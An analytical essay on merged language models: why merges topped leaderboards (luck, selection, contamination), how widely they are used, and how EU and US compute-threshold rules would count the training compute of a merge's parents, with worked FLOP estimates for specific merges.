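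Neither method was clearly better. DARE with TIES produced slightly more bad models and SLERP perhaps a few more good ones, but kosti warns that the sample is small and may be biased. The counts support the concern about bias. Each merge had a 60% chance of using DARE with TIES, so about 66 of the 110 should have used it, but only 49 did. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in a thousand samples. The 60% chance may have changed over time, or some DARE with TIES merges may have failed before anyone tested them, which would mean the method was worse than it looks.

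### Why did merges score so high?

A merge can top a leaderboard because it is better than its parents, because its maker tried many merges and one scored well by chance, or because one of its parents was trained on the test questions. All three can be true of the same model, but they imply different results on new questions.

If the gain is real, the merge should also beat its parents on tests that weren't used to choose it. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata ran the most relevant experiment in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025). They collected 12 public fine-tunes for each of four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They didn't pick the fine-tunes to complement one another, so the collection resembled what a hobbyist finds online. Then they merged random groups of 2 to 12 fine-tunes and tested the merged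 models on 16 benchmarks.

With enough parents, merges made by task arithmetic, which adds up what each fine-tune changed, did better on average than the base model and every one of the fine-tunes. The improvement was generally less than 1% averaged over all the benchmarks. TIES and another method, Model Stock, gave results very close to the base model's. Hitit and colleagues report the average over many random groups instead of the best group, so luck can't have inflated the figures much.

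An average over random groups may understate what a careful maker can achieve. Sakana AI's Japanese mathematics merge solved about twice as many problems as its best parent, but its makers chose parents with different skills and searched for a way to combine them. A merge of several similar chat models doesn't have such different skills to combine.

A real gain of less than 1% could still win a leaderboard. Phil337 complained of people competing over fractions of a point, where a merge only slightly better than its parents could overtake all the other models. Its rank would then make the difference in ability look much larger than it is.

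Luck can add more than that. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly in the long run. On a test of N questions, the typical error in its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{N}}$$

which is about 1.5 percentage points for 1,000 questions. Now suppose that someone makes 100 merges, all equally good, and submits the one with the highest score. If the errors are independent, the best of 100 will be about 2.5 typical errors too high, or nearly 4 points. Averaging six such tests reduces the excess to about 1.6 points. Merges of the same parents tend to get the same questions right, so the true figure would be lower, but it could easily match the real gains that Hitit and colleagues found.

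Selection also happens across a whole community. If a hundred people each submit one merge, the winner is still the best of a hundred, and people then use it as a parent in the next round. Its real improvements carry over to their merges. Its luck mostly disappears on new questions, but some carries over on the old ones because the new merges tend to get the same questions right.

The second leaderboard's results show signs of this kind of repetition. One user, CoolSpring, submitted a fine-tune of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model that scored 4.8. Nine days after uploading it, CoolSpring uploaded two merges with almost the same name, which scored 6.1 and 6.7. The merges' names end in "merge2" and "merge3", so there was presumably at least one earlier attempt. The apparent improvement of a point or two may also mean very little at such low scores.

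Contamination is the most serious charge because it could produce a much larger false gain. A model that saw the test questions during training may remember the answers, and a merge can inherit part of that memory even if its maker doesn't know about it. If contaminated models rise to the top of the leaderboard and people choose parents from there, the contamination spreads. Whole families of merges should then do well on the leaked test but drop sharply on new questions of the same difficulty. A lucky model would also drop, but usually by only a point or two.

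The evidence that this happened is thin. The users in ajibawa-2023's thread made accusations but offered no test results. Phil337 had tried some of the high-ranking models and found them worse, especially at storytelling, which is consistent with contamination but also with luck or a narrow focus on the tests. Hugging Face's staff said they were working on more contamination checks. The second leaderboard had a column for flagged models, but no entry in the November 2024 copy was flagged. That doesn't show the merges were uncontaminated, since the staff may have removed the bad models or had no reliable way of finding them.

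If small merges had ranked high because of leaked answers, they should have dropped when the leaderboard changed to new tests. In the November 2024 results, small merges did score roughly like other models of their size, so the old complaint that 7-billion-parameter merges outranked everything no longer fits. But the new tests were harder, the scoring was different and most of the merges were new, so leaks are only one possible reason for the change.

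Tam, Li and colleagues, in *LLM Merging*, set up a fairer contest at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in December 2024. Entrants merged public models with fewer than 8 billion parameters within a limited compute budget. The organisers judged the results on efficiency and on tests they had kept back from the entrants. Repeated attempts or a leaked public test would not help much under those rules. The Open LLM Leaderboard had no such protection, so its rankings can't show whether its winners were a few points better than their parents or hardly better at all.

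### How much do people use merged models?

Most merges have very few users. ClaudioItaly's collection *Merge* lists three from the mergekit community account, with 2, 5 and 13 downloads. Merges by better-known makers get somewhat more downloads. A March 2026 copy of suayptalha's *Merge Models* lists merges from early 2025 with 13, 19, 57 and about 1,240. Hugging Face's listings normally count only the past month's downloads, so the lifetime totals are probably higher.

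Most models on Hugging Face, merged or not, get few downloads. The AI Wire reports that 85.6% of them have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads. In March, Hugging Face put the share with fewer than 200 downloads at about half, so the two reports may have counted differently. Interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) breaks down downloads by how the models were made. The three leading methods were fine-tuning (21%), further pretraining (16%) and quantization (4%), so merging presumably accounted for less than 4%.

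Download counts can be too high or too low. Automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, which inflates the numbers for small models. But people who run models at home often download a compressed copy that someone else posted, and those downloads don't count toward the original. Of 28,531 such conversions of Qwen models in one popular format, Qwen published only 54. A popular merge may therefore have many more users than the download count on its own page suggests.

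Hobbyists were still making merges in the summer of 2026. Elsephire's *Fused Models*, a collection of merges made mostly with task arithmetic, was updated in July. *Model Merging* (2026) describes combining fine-tunes for different tasks as by far the most widely adopted kind of merging in the open-source community, partly because it doesn't require the original training data. But there is no sign that merges have reached a large audience. A rule applied to each merge separately would mostly cover files that hardly anyone downloads, and a few popular merges would account for most of the users.

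## Which rules add the parents' compute together?

The clearest rule that adds the parents' compute together is paragraph 121 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). When a model is made by merging or averaging existing weights, or by reusing them in another way, such as starting new training from them, the compute that trained those weights counts toward the new model's cumulative total. That total is the figure used for the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. California and New York also count compute that went into an earlier version of a model, but their laws depend much more on who did the training.

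### What the Commission's rule rests on

The guidelines are the Commission's non-binding interpretation of the AI Act. Article 51(2) of the Act refers to the cumulative amount of computation used for a model's training. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes in that amount activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". (Synthetic data is training data that a model generated.) Merging isn't among the examples. The guidelines add a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and paragraph 121 applies this rule to merges.

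Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative reading of the Act. Someone who made a merge could argue there that the Act counts only the merged model's own training, and that the parents were separate models trained by other people. The Commission could answer that every number in a plain average comes from the parents' training and that nothing else gave the merge its abilities. The Commission's argument looks stronger, since otherwise a merged model would count as having had almost no training. But it only supports counting the parents' training, and doesn't settle how to add up their totals when they overlap.

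The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines whatever their formal status, but it promises to assess each case individually. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that it has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its approach so far seems fairly gentle. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and intends to use its formal powers when those fail.

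### From "smaller models" to merging

The AI Office consulted the public on an earlier draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, between 22 April and 22 May 2025. The draft already had a rule for combined models but described them differently. It covered a model made by combining "a number of smaller models", such as a mixture-of-experts model, and models that integrate existing parameters, for instance as the starting point for training.

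The mixture-of-experts example was a poor choice. Developers normally train the experts and the router together as a single network, so there are no earlier models whose compute could be added. The example does fit the less common case where a hobbyist assembles the experts from existing models.

"Smaller" was awkward too, because the parents of an averaged model are the same size as the result. The word suggests that the AI Office had in mind a large model built from smaller ones, which is close to the worry about split training. The draft would probably have covered averaging anyway, because averaging integrates existing parameters, but a hobbyist could have read the passage without recognising their own merge in it.

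In the July text the Commission dropped both "smaller" and mixture-of-experts, and named weight merging and weight averaging instead. Paragraph 121 gives no reason for the change. Whatever the reason, community merges are now plainly within the wording. Several related rules changed at the same time:

| | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Combined models | Smaller models combined, or existing parameters integrated | Weights merged or averaged, or existing weights integrated |
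| Synthetic data | Counted, with reasonable estimates allowed | Counted only if the data isn't public |
| Parent model in distillation | Not mentioned | Left out |
| Imprecision allowed | Approximations that change the result by less than 5% | An overall error of 30% of the estimate |
| Threshold for a general-purpose model | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |

Most of these changes help providers. The Commission explains the last one in a footnote. The draft had based its lower threshold partly on small models that academic groups and research non-profits trained purely for research, and the Commission decided that such models were unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. So it was concerned about covering too many non-commercial developers, at least at the lower threshold. Paragraph 121 has no similar concession for people who merge models as a hobby.

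Paragraph 121 also leaves out a condition that would help hobbyists. The draft had a separate rule for people who modify somebody else's model, which also added the original model's compute to the modification's. But if the original was below 10^25 FLOP, that rule applied the sum only when the modifier knew the original's total or could reasonably be expected to know it. Without that condition, a hobbyist who merges five downloaded models has to find all five totals.

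### Did the text change in 2026?

The European Commission apparently hasn't amended its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI. Its page for the guidelines offers the July 2025 text and, in May 2026, listed no amended version. *EU AI Act News*, from the legal news site Mondaq, gives 18 July 2026 as the publication date of guidelines on general-purpose AI, but this is most likely a slip, since the day and month match the 2025 text.

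The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026, links the amendment to implementation problems such as missing technical standards. The amendment mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The provisions on general-purpose models continue to apply as planned, according to the National Law Review.

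The 10^25 threshold is more likely to change than the rule for adding the parents' compute. The Commission can change the threshold on its own through secondary legislation called a delegated act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, even though observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold in the coming months.

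A higher threshold would exempt many merges without any change to paragraph 121. If the Commission raised it to 10^26 FLOP, the parents' combined training compute could be ten times as large before a merge crossed the threshold.

### One model, two totals

Paragraph 118 gives "training compute" two meanings. To find out whether a model crosses the systemic-risk line, its provider uses the cumulative count, which includes the compute used to train the parents of a merge. For a model below the line, training compute means only the compute that directly contributed to updating the model's parameters.

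The narrower count matters because the Commission also uses compute to decide which models are general-purpose. A model usually qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties, and providers of models with systemic risk have more.

The narrow count of a merge is unclear. Averaging two 8-billion-parameter models sets every weight in the new model but takes only about 10^10 operations. If those are the only updates to the new model's parameters, its training compute is effectively zero. Alternatively, the parents' training directly contributed to the new weights by producing the values that were averaged, so it should count in full. Paragraph 121 doesn't resolve this because it mentions only the cumulative total.

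The first reading produces a strange jump in the official figure when the parents' total compute crosses the systemic-risk line. Suppose the parents of one merge add up to 9×10^24 FLOP and the parents of another to 1.1×10^25. The first merge is below the line, so it gets the narrow count, and its training compute is almost nothing. The second is above the line, so it gets the cumulative count of 1.1×10^25, which is about a thousand trillion times the first merge's figure.

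In practice the jump may not matter much. The Commission treats the 10^23 threshold as only an indication. A model below it still counts as general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks, and a model above it doesn't count if it can only do a narrow set, such as transcribing speech. A merge of two chat models can usually do whatever chat models do, so the AI Office could call it general-purpose based on its abilities, however it reads paragraph 118.

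### Why does a merge count when distillation doesn't?

In distillation, a developer trains a new model (the student) to imitate the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). The student gains some of the teacher's abilities but none of its weights. Under paragraph 122, providers may leave the compute used to train the teacher out of the cumulative total. They may also leave out compute used for model evaluations, failed experiments whose results the developer discarded, and generating publicly accessible synthetic data.

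The exclusion can make a very large difference. Suppose that a developer uses Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 to write one trillion tokens of text, keeps the text private, and trains a new 8-billion-parameter model on it. At 2 operations per parameter per token for generating text and 6 for training, the compute is:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{generating the text:}\quad & 2 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{12} = 8.1 \times 10^{23} \\
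\text{training the student:}\quad & 6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{12} = 4.8 \times 10^{22}
\end{aligned}$$

The student's cumulative total is about 8.6×10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the systemic-risk line. The compute used to generate the text counts because the text is private, and it would count even for samples that the developer discarded. If the developer published the text, only the 4.8×10^22 FLOP for the student's own training would count. Adding Meta's training run for the teacher to the student's total would bring it to 3.9×10^25 FLOP, almost four times the line.

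This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's general rule that all compute contributing to a model's capabilities should count. The teacher's training obviously contributed to the student, and may well have contributed more than a typical extra parent contributes to a merge, since Hitit and colleagues found that merging random public fine-tunes improved average scores by less than 1%. If the aim is to track capability, the Commission may have the two cases reversed.

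There are better reasons for the difference, though they are mostly about administration and evasion. One is that a provider often can't identify the teacher. Text written by AI models is common on the internet, and the Commission leaves out public synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. A developer who trains on web pages is distilling a little from dozens of unknown models. A merge, by contrast, has a definite set of parent files, and a mergekit recipe names at least the direct ones.

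Distillation also differs from merging in that it requires training. A student trained on little compute will usually be weaker than its teacher, so a regulator can still infer something about the student's capability from its own training compute. The regulator can't infer a merged model's capability from the number of operations in the merge.

The AI Office also gave a relevant argument in its draft rule for modifiers. When an original model is below the systemic-risk line, its provider has had no duty to assess systemic risks, so nobody has checked for them when a modification takes the total over the line. The same is true of a merge whose parents are all below the line, but a powerful teacher may well be above it and have been assessed already. However, this argument gives little reason to add up the compute of parents that were already above the line, and it gives some reason to count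 teachers that were below it.

That last point leaves a loophole. In the earlier example of split training, the developer's two copies each took 8×10^24 FLOP in total, and averaging them would cross the line. If the developer instead keeps training the first copy to imitate the second, the first copy's compute counts in full, but the compute used to train the second doesn't count. The developer can then spend up to 2×10^24 FLOP on generating text and further training without the result exceeding 10^25 FLOP.

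Only testing would show whether that works as well as a merge, and 2×10^24 FLOP is still a lot of compute. Merging takes minutes, so paragraph 121 at least closes the quick way around the threshold. The distinction between merging and distillation is therefore defensible as a practical line based on what people can trace and how easily they can cheat, but not as a measure of what went into a model.

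### Does a shared base count once or twice?

Under paragraph 121, the provider is to include the compute "used to train the combined model weights". The Commission doesn't say whether the compute for a base model shared by several parents counts once for each parent or only once in total.

Let B be the compute of the base model and F_i the compute that fine-tuning added to parent i. For n parents, the two possible totals are:

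$$C_{\text{naive}} = nB + \sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i \qquad\qquad C_{\text{distinct}} = B + \sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i$$

Suppose the base took 2×10^24 FLOP and each fine-tune added 1% of that, or 2×10^22. Under the naive sum, a merge crosses the systemic-risk threshold once it has five parents, with a total of 1.01×10^25. The same merge totals 2.1×10^24 under the distinct count, which would require more than 400 parents to cross the threshold.

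Counting only distinct compute fits the Act's wording better. The Act refers to an amount of computation *used*, and whoever trained the base model used that computation once. A naive sum of 1.01×10^25 includes about 8×10^24 operations that no computer performed. The Commission's general rule also supports this reading, since it includes all compute that contributed to the model, and a pretraining run is still one run however many parents share it.

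Still, the most obvious way to follow paragraph 121 is to look up each parent's total and add them, which gives the naive sum. With two parents, that sum is already almost twice the distinct count, so the difference exceeds the permitted error of 30%.

Merges of merges make this worse. If someone merges two fine-tunes, merges the result with another merge of the same kind, and so on, the naive sum doubles with every generation. After g generations it is about

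$$2^{g} \times B$$

If the base model took 2×10^24 FLOP to train, the naive sum for a third-generation merge is 1.6×10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold even though the merge descends from a single pretraining run. Some lines of descent on Hugging Face run to 40 generations. Not every step in them is a merge, but 40 rounds of pairwise merging would give a naive sum of around 2×10^36 FLOP, which is absurd. If the Commission meant the naive sum, it can't have had repeated merging in mind.

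The distinct count avoids the absurdity but needs a family tree. Totals for the direct parents aren't enough, because they don't show which training runs the parents share. They do give limits:

$$\max_i C_i \;\le\; C_{\text{distinct}} \;\le\; \sum_i C_i$$

Here C_i is the true total for parent i, with its own shared ancestors counted once. If the parents' totals add up to 10^25 FLOP or less, the merge does not exceed the threshold on either count. If one parent is already above the threshold, so is the merge. The merge's maker needs to trace its ancestry only when the sum is above the threshold but no single parent is. In those cases, the missing model cards and unrecorded parents on Hugging Face become a legal problem.

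The Commission also sets no minimum share. A parent's compute counts in full whether its weight in an average is 1% or 99%. If a frankenmerge takes 8 of a model's 32 layers, all of that model's compute apparently counts, although "the combined model weights" could conceivably refer only to the copied layers. Task arithmetic lets a user subtract a parent's changes to remove some behaviour, and it isn't clear whether the training behind those changes "contributed" to the resulting model.

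One added sentence and an example could settle all this. The guidelines give examples for simpler questions, such as whether a chess model is general-purpose. The Commission has said it will review the guidelines when practical experience or technical developments make that necessary, and that it may then amend or withdraw them.

### American laws look at who did the training

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. This also adds up compute over a model's history, but the statute describes a single earlier model and changes to it. The definition doesn't mention merging. A court might treat adding a second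 parent as a material modification of the first, but it would still have to decide whether that modification included the second parent's pretraining.

That question hardly matters for hobbyists, because the statute defines a frontier developer as a person who trained, or began to train, a frontier model and who used or intends to use the required amount of computing power. Someone who averages two downloaded models has used perhaps 10^11 operations. Even if California counted every parent's training compute in full, the hobbyist wouldn't be the one who had used it.

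A company that splits a run of 1.2×10^26 operations into two pieces and merges them, by contrast, can't say that someone else did the training, because it used all the compute itself. Whether it is covered depends on whether the merged model counts as one model trained with the whole amount, which is arguable under the statute. But California's rule at least takes into account who used the compute, which is the feature that best separates the company from the hobbyist.

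The definition also has a gap. Two unrelated companies could each train a model with fewer than 10^26 operations, and a third could merge them. None of the three would have used enough compute to be a frontier developer. This seems unlikely among rival firms, but it could matter for a research consortium.

SB 53 also has a revenue threshold. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to frontier developers whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, is above $500 million. This exempts individuals from those duties, whatever they merge, but it also leaves a small company with a dangerous model subject only to the lighter duties.

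The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Unlike the Commission, the legislators considered whether a model was distilled from a powerful model, but they used a spending floor to exclude amateurs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it much closer to California's law, including a $500 million revenue threshold. It takes effect in January 2027.

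### A rule that exempted published weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued an export rule, usually called the AI diffusion rule, that restricted sending the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad. Its threshold was also 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights, as well as models built on them if the further training was small relative to the whole. In May 2025 the department announced that it was rescinding the rule.

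The exemption made sense for an export control, because restricting a lightly modified copy achieves very little if anyone in the world can already download the parent. The same reasoning applies to a merge of two published models, since a foreign buyer could download both and merge them in minutes.

The reasoning carries over less clearly to systemic risk. The question there is whether the merged model can do something its parents can't, and publishing the parents doesn't show whether it can. An exemption for published weights would also be easy to exploit. A developer could split a training run in two, publish both halves, and merge them the next day.

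### Limits on training runs

Draft international agreements have much lower thresholds and much harsher consequences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligent AI, published one through its Technical Governance Team in November 2025. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. It would also monitor training runs of 10^22 FLOP and up.

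These rules limit training runs, and a merge is hardly a training run. Two models of 8×10^23 FLOP would each be legal to train, and averaging them takes almost no compute. To catch training split across runs, such a limit therefore needs either a sum over parents, like the Commission's, or a rule that treats several runs with one purpose as a single run.

The other two limits would also make it harder to split a run. Models from separate pretraining runs don't average well, so a developer would have to start from a common base and train several copies of it further. If each copy can receive only 10^23 FLOP, a developer who starts from a base of 10^24 needs ten copies to double the compute. To avoid monitoring entirely, the developer would have to divide 10^24 FLOP into at least a hundred runs. Supervisors could see any larger runs during training and ask what they were for.

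Older models are harder to deal with because supervisors can't monitor training that finished years ago, and thousands of capable models are already on people's hard drives. A rule that adds up the parents' compute would make it illegal to merge some of them, but a government would be very unlikely to notice a merge that takes a few minutes on a home computer.

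## Which merges would the sum push over a threshold?

Whether a merge exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP depends mostly on whether a base model shared by several parents is counted once or several times. The naive sum counts it every time, which puts an ordinary merge of two 70-billion-parameter fine-tunes over the threshold, as well as a merge of small models after enough generations of merging. The distinct count includes it only once, and hardly any hobbyist's merge then exceeds the threshold. At 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the strictest draft agreements, both methods catch some models that run on a home computer. At 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, neither method catches many merges.

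The totals below come from the 6PD formula and cover pretraining only. Fine-tuning usually adds about 1%, which matters in only a few cases.

### Merges of small models

A merge of two fine-tunes of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 would exceed a threshold of 10^24 FLOP on the naive sum, which counts the base model's training twice (1.44×10^24), but not on the distinct count, which counts it once (7.2×10^23). *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, also estimates 7.2×10^23 FLOP for an 8-billion-parameter Llama base.

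The distinct count doesn't help with newer models of the same size. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens, or about 1.7×10^24 FLOP, so it is over the lower threshold before anyone merges it. Two fine-tunes of it have a naive sum of about 3.5×10^24 FLOP.

The naive sum rises quickly as parents are added. Hitit and colleagues collected 12 fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B, including one for Italian and one for finance, judging by their names. A merge of all 12 has a naive sum of 8.6×10^24, and two more parents would take it over the EU's threshold. The distinct count is only 7.2×10^23 plus a little for each fine-tune.

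A hobbyist can reach the same place in steps. Suppose that someone starts with 16 fine-tunes of the 8-billion-parameter Llama and merges them in pairs, then merges the eight results in pairs, and so on until one model is left. That takes four generations and 15 merges. The naive sum is

$$16 \times 7.2 \times 10^{23} = 1.15 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

which is over the line, even though Meta trained the base once. The 15 merges together take about 2×10^11 operations.

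### Merges of 70-billion-parameter models

People do merge fine-tunes of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, for which the naive sum is 1.26×10^25 FLOP and the distinct count is half that. *Nemotron3.3*, by the Hugging Face user avar6, combines Nvidia's fine-tune of Llama 3.1 70B with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, using task arithmetic to add both models' weight changes at full size.

This merge shows that both counts are hard to settle. Task arithmetic also needs the base model, so the recipe lists three 70-billion-parameter models. Counting the base as a separate ingredient raises the naive sum to 1.89×10^25.

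The distinct count depends on whether Llama 3.3 came from the same pretraining run as Llama 3.1. If Meta had trained it from scratch, the distinct count would also be 1.26×10^25. The European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3.3* entry notes that Meta never put a separate base model for it on Hugging Face, so nobody outside Meta can compare the two. But Llama 3.3 most likely came from the same run, with new post-training, because Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* (2024) model card gives a token count of "15T+" and a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, and both match what *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports for the earlier release.

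Older models of this size have much lower totals. Rickard's *Model Merge (Frankenmerge)* describes Goliath as a 120-billion-parameter merge of two fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Goliath dates from the Llama 2 era, when Meta trained on 1.8 trillion tokens, so its naive sum is about 1.5×10^24 and its distinct count is about 7.6×10^23. The merge of two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models has almost the same totals, though it is a fifteenth of Goliath's size.

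### The three-parent Chimera

DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera is probably the most powerful merge considered here. TNG Technology Consulting's *Release of DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera* (2025) names its parents as DeepSeek's R1-0528, R1 and V3-0324. All three descend from DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. With the 14.8 trillion training tokens usually given for V3, one pretraining run comes to

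$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

and three of them to 9.86×10^24. The naive sum is therefore just below the EU's line, before adding the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into a reasoning model. The gap is only 1.4×10^23 FLOP. If later training added more than about 1.5% to each parent, the Chimera is over. It might well have, particularly since R1-0528 is an update of R1 and the naive sum would count R1's reinforcement learning twice.

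The choice of P matters far more. In the Commission's version of the formula, P is the total number of parameters, but that version isn't meant for mixture-of-experts models. Someone who missed that and set P to 671 billion would get 6×10^25 for one parent and 1.8×10^26 for three. The three-parent figure is above even the American threshold.

TNG's first Chimera had two parents, R1 and V3-0324, so naively adding up their training compute gives 6.6×10^24 operations. *Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Chimera takes only the routed experts (those the router chooses among) from R1 and everything else from V3-0324. The merging program goes through 91,991 tensors and writes out a new set of files. A weighted average of three such models needs about five operations per weight, or 3×10^12 in total.

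### One model used twice

*llama 3.3 merged*, by the user Ereeeeef3, is a stacked model whose recipe lists the first 32 layers of Llama 3.3 70B twice. According to a comment in the recipe, the repetition is meant to increase the number of parameters. But the original has 80 layers and the merge has only 64, so the merge is smaller, at 56.9 billion parameters. It also lacks the second half of the original network, and almost certainly can't write a sensible sentence.

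A regulator who added up the recipe line by line would get 1.26×10^25 FLOP for this broken model, which is above the EU's threshold, while the intact original stays below it at 6.3×10^24. The same file listed twice is obviously one parent, so the sum has to remove duplicates. But then it is hard to see why a base model inside two fine-tunes should count twice. The same question applies to RYS-XLarge, the leaderboard winner that reportedly repeats its own layers.

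*Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models Before and After* (2026) stacks layers from Llama 2 7B on layers from its chat version. The base model took about 7.6×10^22 FLOP to train, so the naive sum, which counts that training twice, is about 1.5×10^23. This is far below the thresholds in this comparison but above the 10^23 figure that the Commission uses as a sign of a general-purpose model.

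### Checkpoints of one run

AI laboratories also merge models, though they rarely call it that. Near the end of a training run, a laboratory can save several checkpoints and average them to smooth out noise. Meta made the final pretrained Llama 3 this way. *Puro-2B* (2026) documents a small example. The released model is the plain average of six checkpoints from steps 222,100 to 222,569 of one run, a span of only about 2.95 billion tokens. At the same number of tokens per step, the whole run used about 1.4 trillion tokens, which would take about 1.7×10^22 FLOP for a 2-billion-parameter model.

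Each checkpoint's training history includes nearly the whole run, so adding the six histories gives 1.0×10^23 FLOP. Counting the shared training only once gives 1.7×10^22, because the last checkpoint's history includes all the others. Some projects average more than six checkpoints. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports the best overall rank for an average of 13, and *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) tests up to 20. Averaging 20 checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter Llama run would give a naive sum of 1.4×10^25 FLOP, and averaging only three from the 405-billion-parameter run would give 1.1×10^26.

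Nobody would defend those totals, and a laboratory doesn't have to worry about them under the guidelines. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pretraining run as part of that model's lifecycle, so the checkpoints aren't separate models. The guidelines treat modifications by anyone else differently. Two fine-tunes on Hugging Face share almost as much of their history as two late checkpoints do, but only the laboratory has clear permission to count that shared history once.

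A marginal count, which includes only the compute used for the merge itself, would catch too few models. A laboratory could average its last two checkpoints and reduce its counted compute from 3.8×10^25 FLOP to about 10^12. To prevent this, a marginal rule would have to include the same developer's earlier training.

### Parents with different bases

When the parents come from separate pretraining runs, the naive sum equals the distinct count. Such merges are rare because the parents' weights don't line up, but Fan, Hou and colleagues merged Qwen models of different sizes in *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026). They either padded the smaller model with zeros and neutral values to fit the larger one, or cut the larger one down, before taking a weighted average. Near-equal shares often ruined the merged model, so they gave the lesser parent a share of between 1% and 5%.

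One of their pairs is Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. *UberWeb* lists 36 trillion tokens for the smaller Qwen3 models. If the same holds for these two, the total is

$$6 \times (14 + 32) \times 10^{9} \times (36 \times 10^{12}) = 9.9 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This merge is so close to the threshold that the result depends on how the parameter counts are rounded. It crosses if the two models together have more than 46.3 billion parameters. Alibaba's own figures are about 14.8 and 32.8 billion, or 47.6 billion together, which puts the summed training compute at 1.03×10^25 FLOP.

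Fan and colleagues cut Qwen2.5-32B down to the size of Qwen2.5-3B and mixed it into the smaller model at no more than 5%. Training each parent on 18 trillion tokens took 3.5×10^24 FLOP for the 32B model and 3.2×10^23 for the 3B model. Counting both parents in full gives the merged 3-billion-parameter model a total of 3.8×10^24 FLOP, over nine tenths of it from the 32B model.

Here are the main cases together:

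| Merge | Naive sum | Distinct compute | Marginal compute | Highest threshold crossed, naive | Highest threshold crossed, distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fine-tunes of Llama 3 8B | 1.4×10^24 | 7.2×10^23 | 10^10 | 10^24 | none |
| Two fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B | 3.5×10^24 | 1.7×10^24 | 10^10 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Twelve fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B | 8.6×10^24 | 7.2×10^23 | 10^11 | 10^24 | none |
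| Sixteen fine-tunes of Llama 3 8B, merged in pairs for four generations | 1.15×10^25 | 7.2×10^23 | 2×10^11 | 10^25 | none |
| Goliath 120B | 1.5×10^24 | 7.6×10^23 | 0 | 10^24 | none |
| Two fine-tunes of Llama 3 70B | 1.26×10^25 | 6.3×10^24 | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^24 |
| R1T2 Chimera, before reinforcement learning | 9.9×10^24 | 3.3×10^24 | 3×10^12 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with 32 layers listed twice | 1.26×10^25 | 6.3×10^24 | 0 | 10^25 | 10^24 |
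| Six checkpoints of Puro-2B | 1.0×10^23 | 1.7×10^22 | 10^10 | none | none |
| Three checkpoints of Llama 3 405B (hypothetical) | 1.1×10^26 | 3.8×10^25 | 10^12 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Qwen3-14B with Qwen3-32B | 1.0×10^25 | 1.0×10^25 | 10^11 | 10^25, barely | 10^25, barely |

### Double counting and recursion

A single formula covers the shared bases and the merges of merges. Let F_r be the compute of training run r, and let n_r be the number of routes by which that run's results reach the merged model. Then

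$$C_{\text{naive}} = \sum_r n_r F_r \qquad\qquad C_{\text{distinct}} = \sum_r F_r$$

In a merge of two fine-tunes, the base reaches the result by two routes, and after four generations of pairwise merging by 16.

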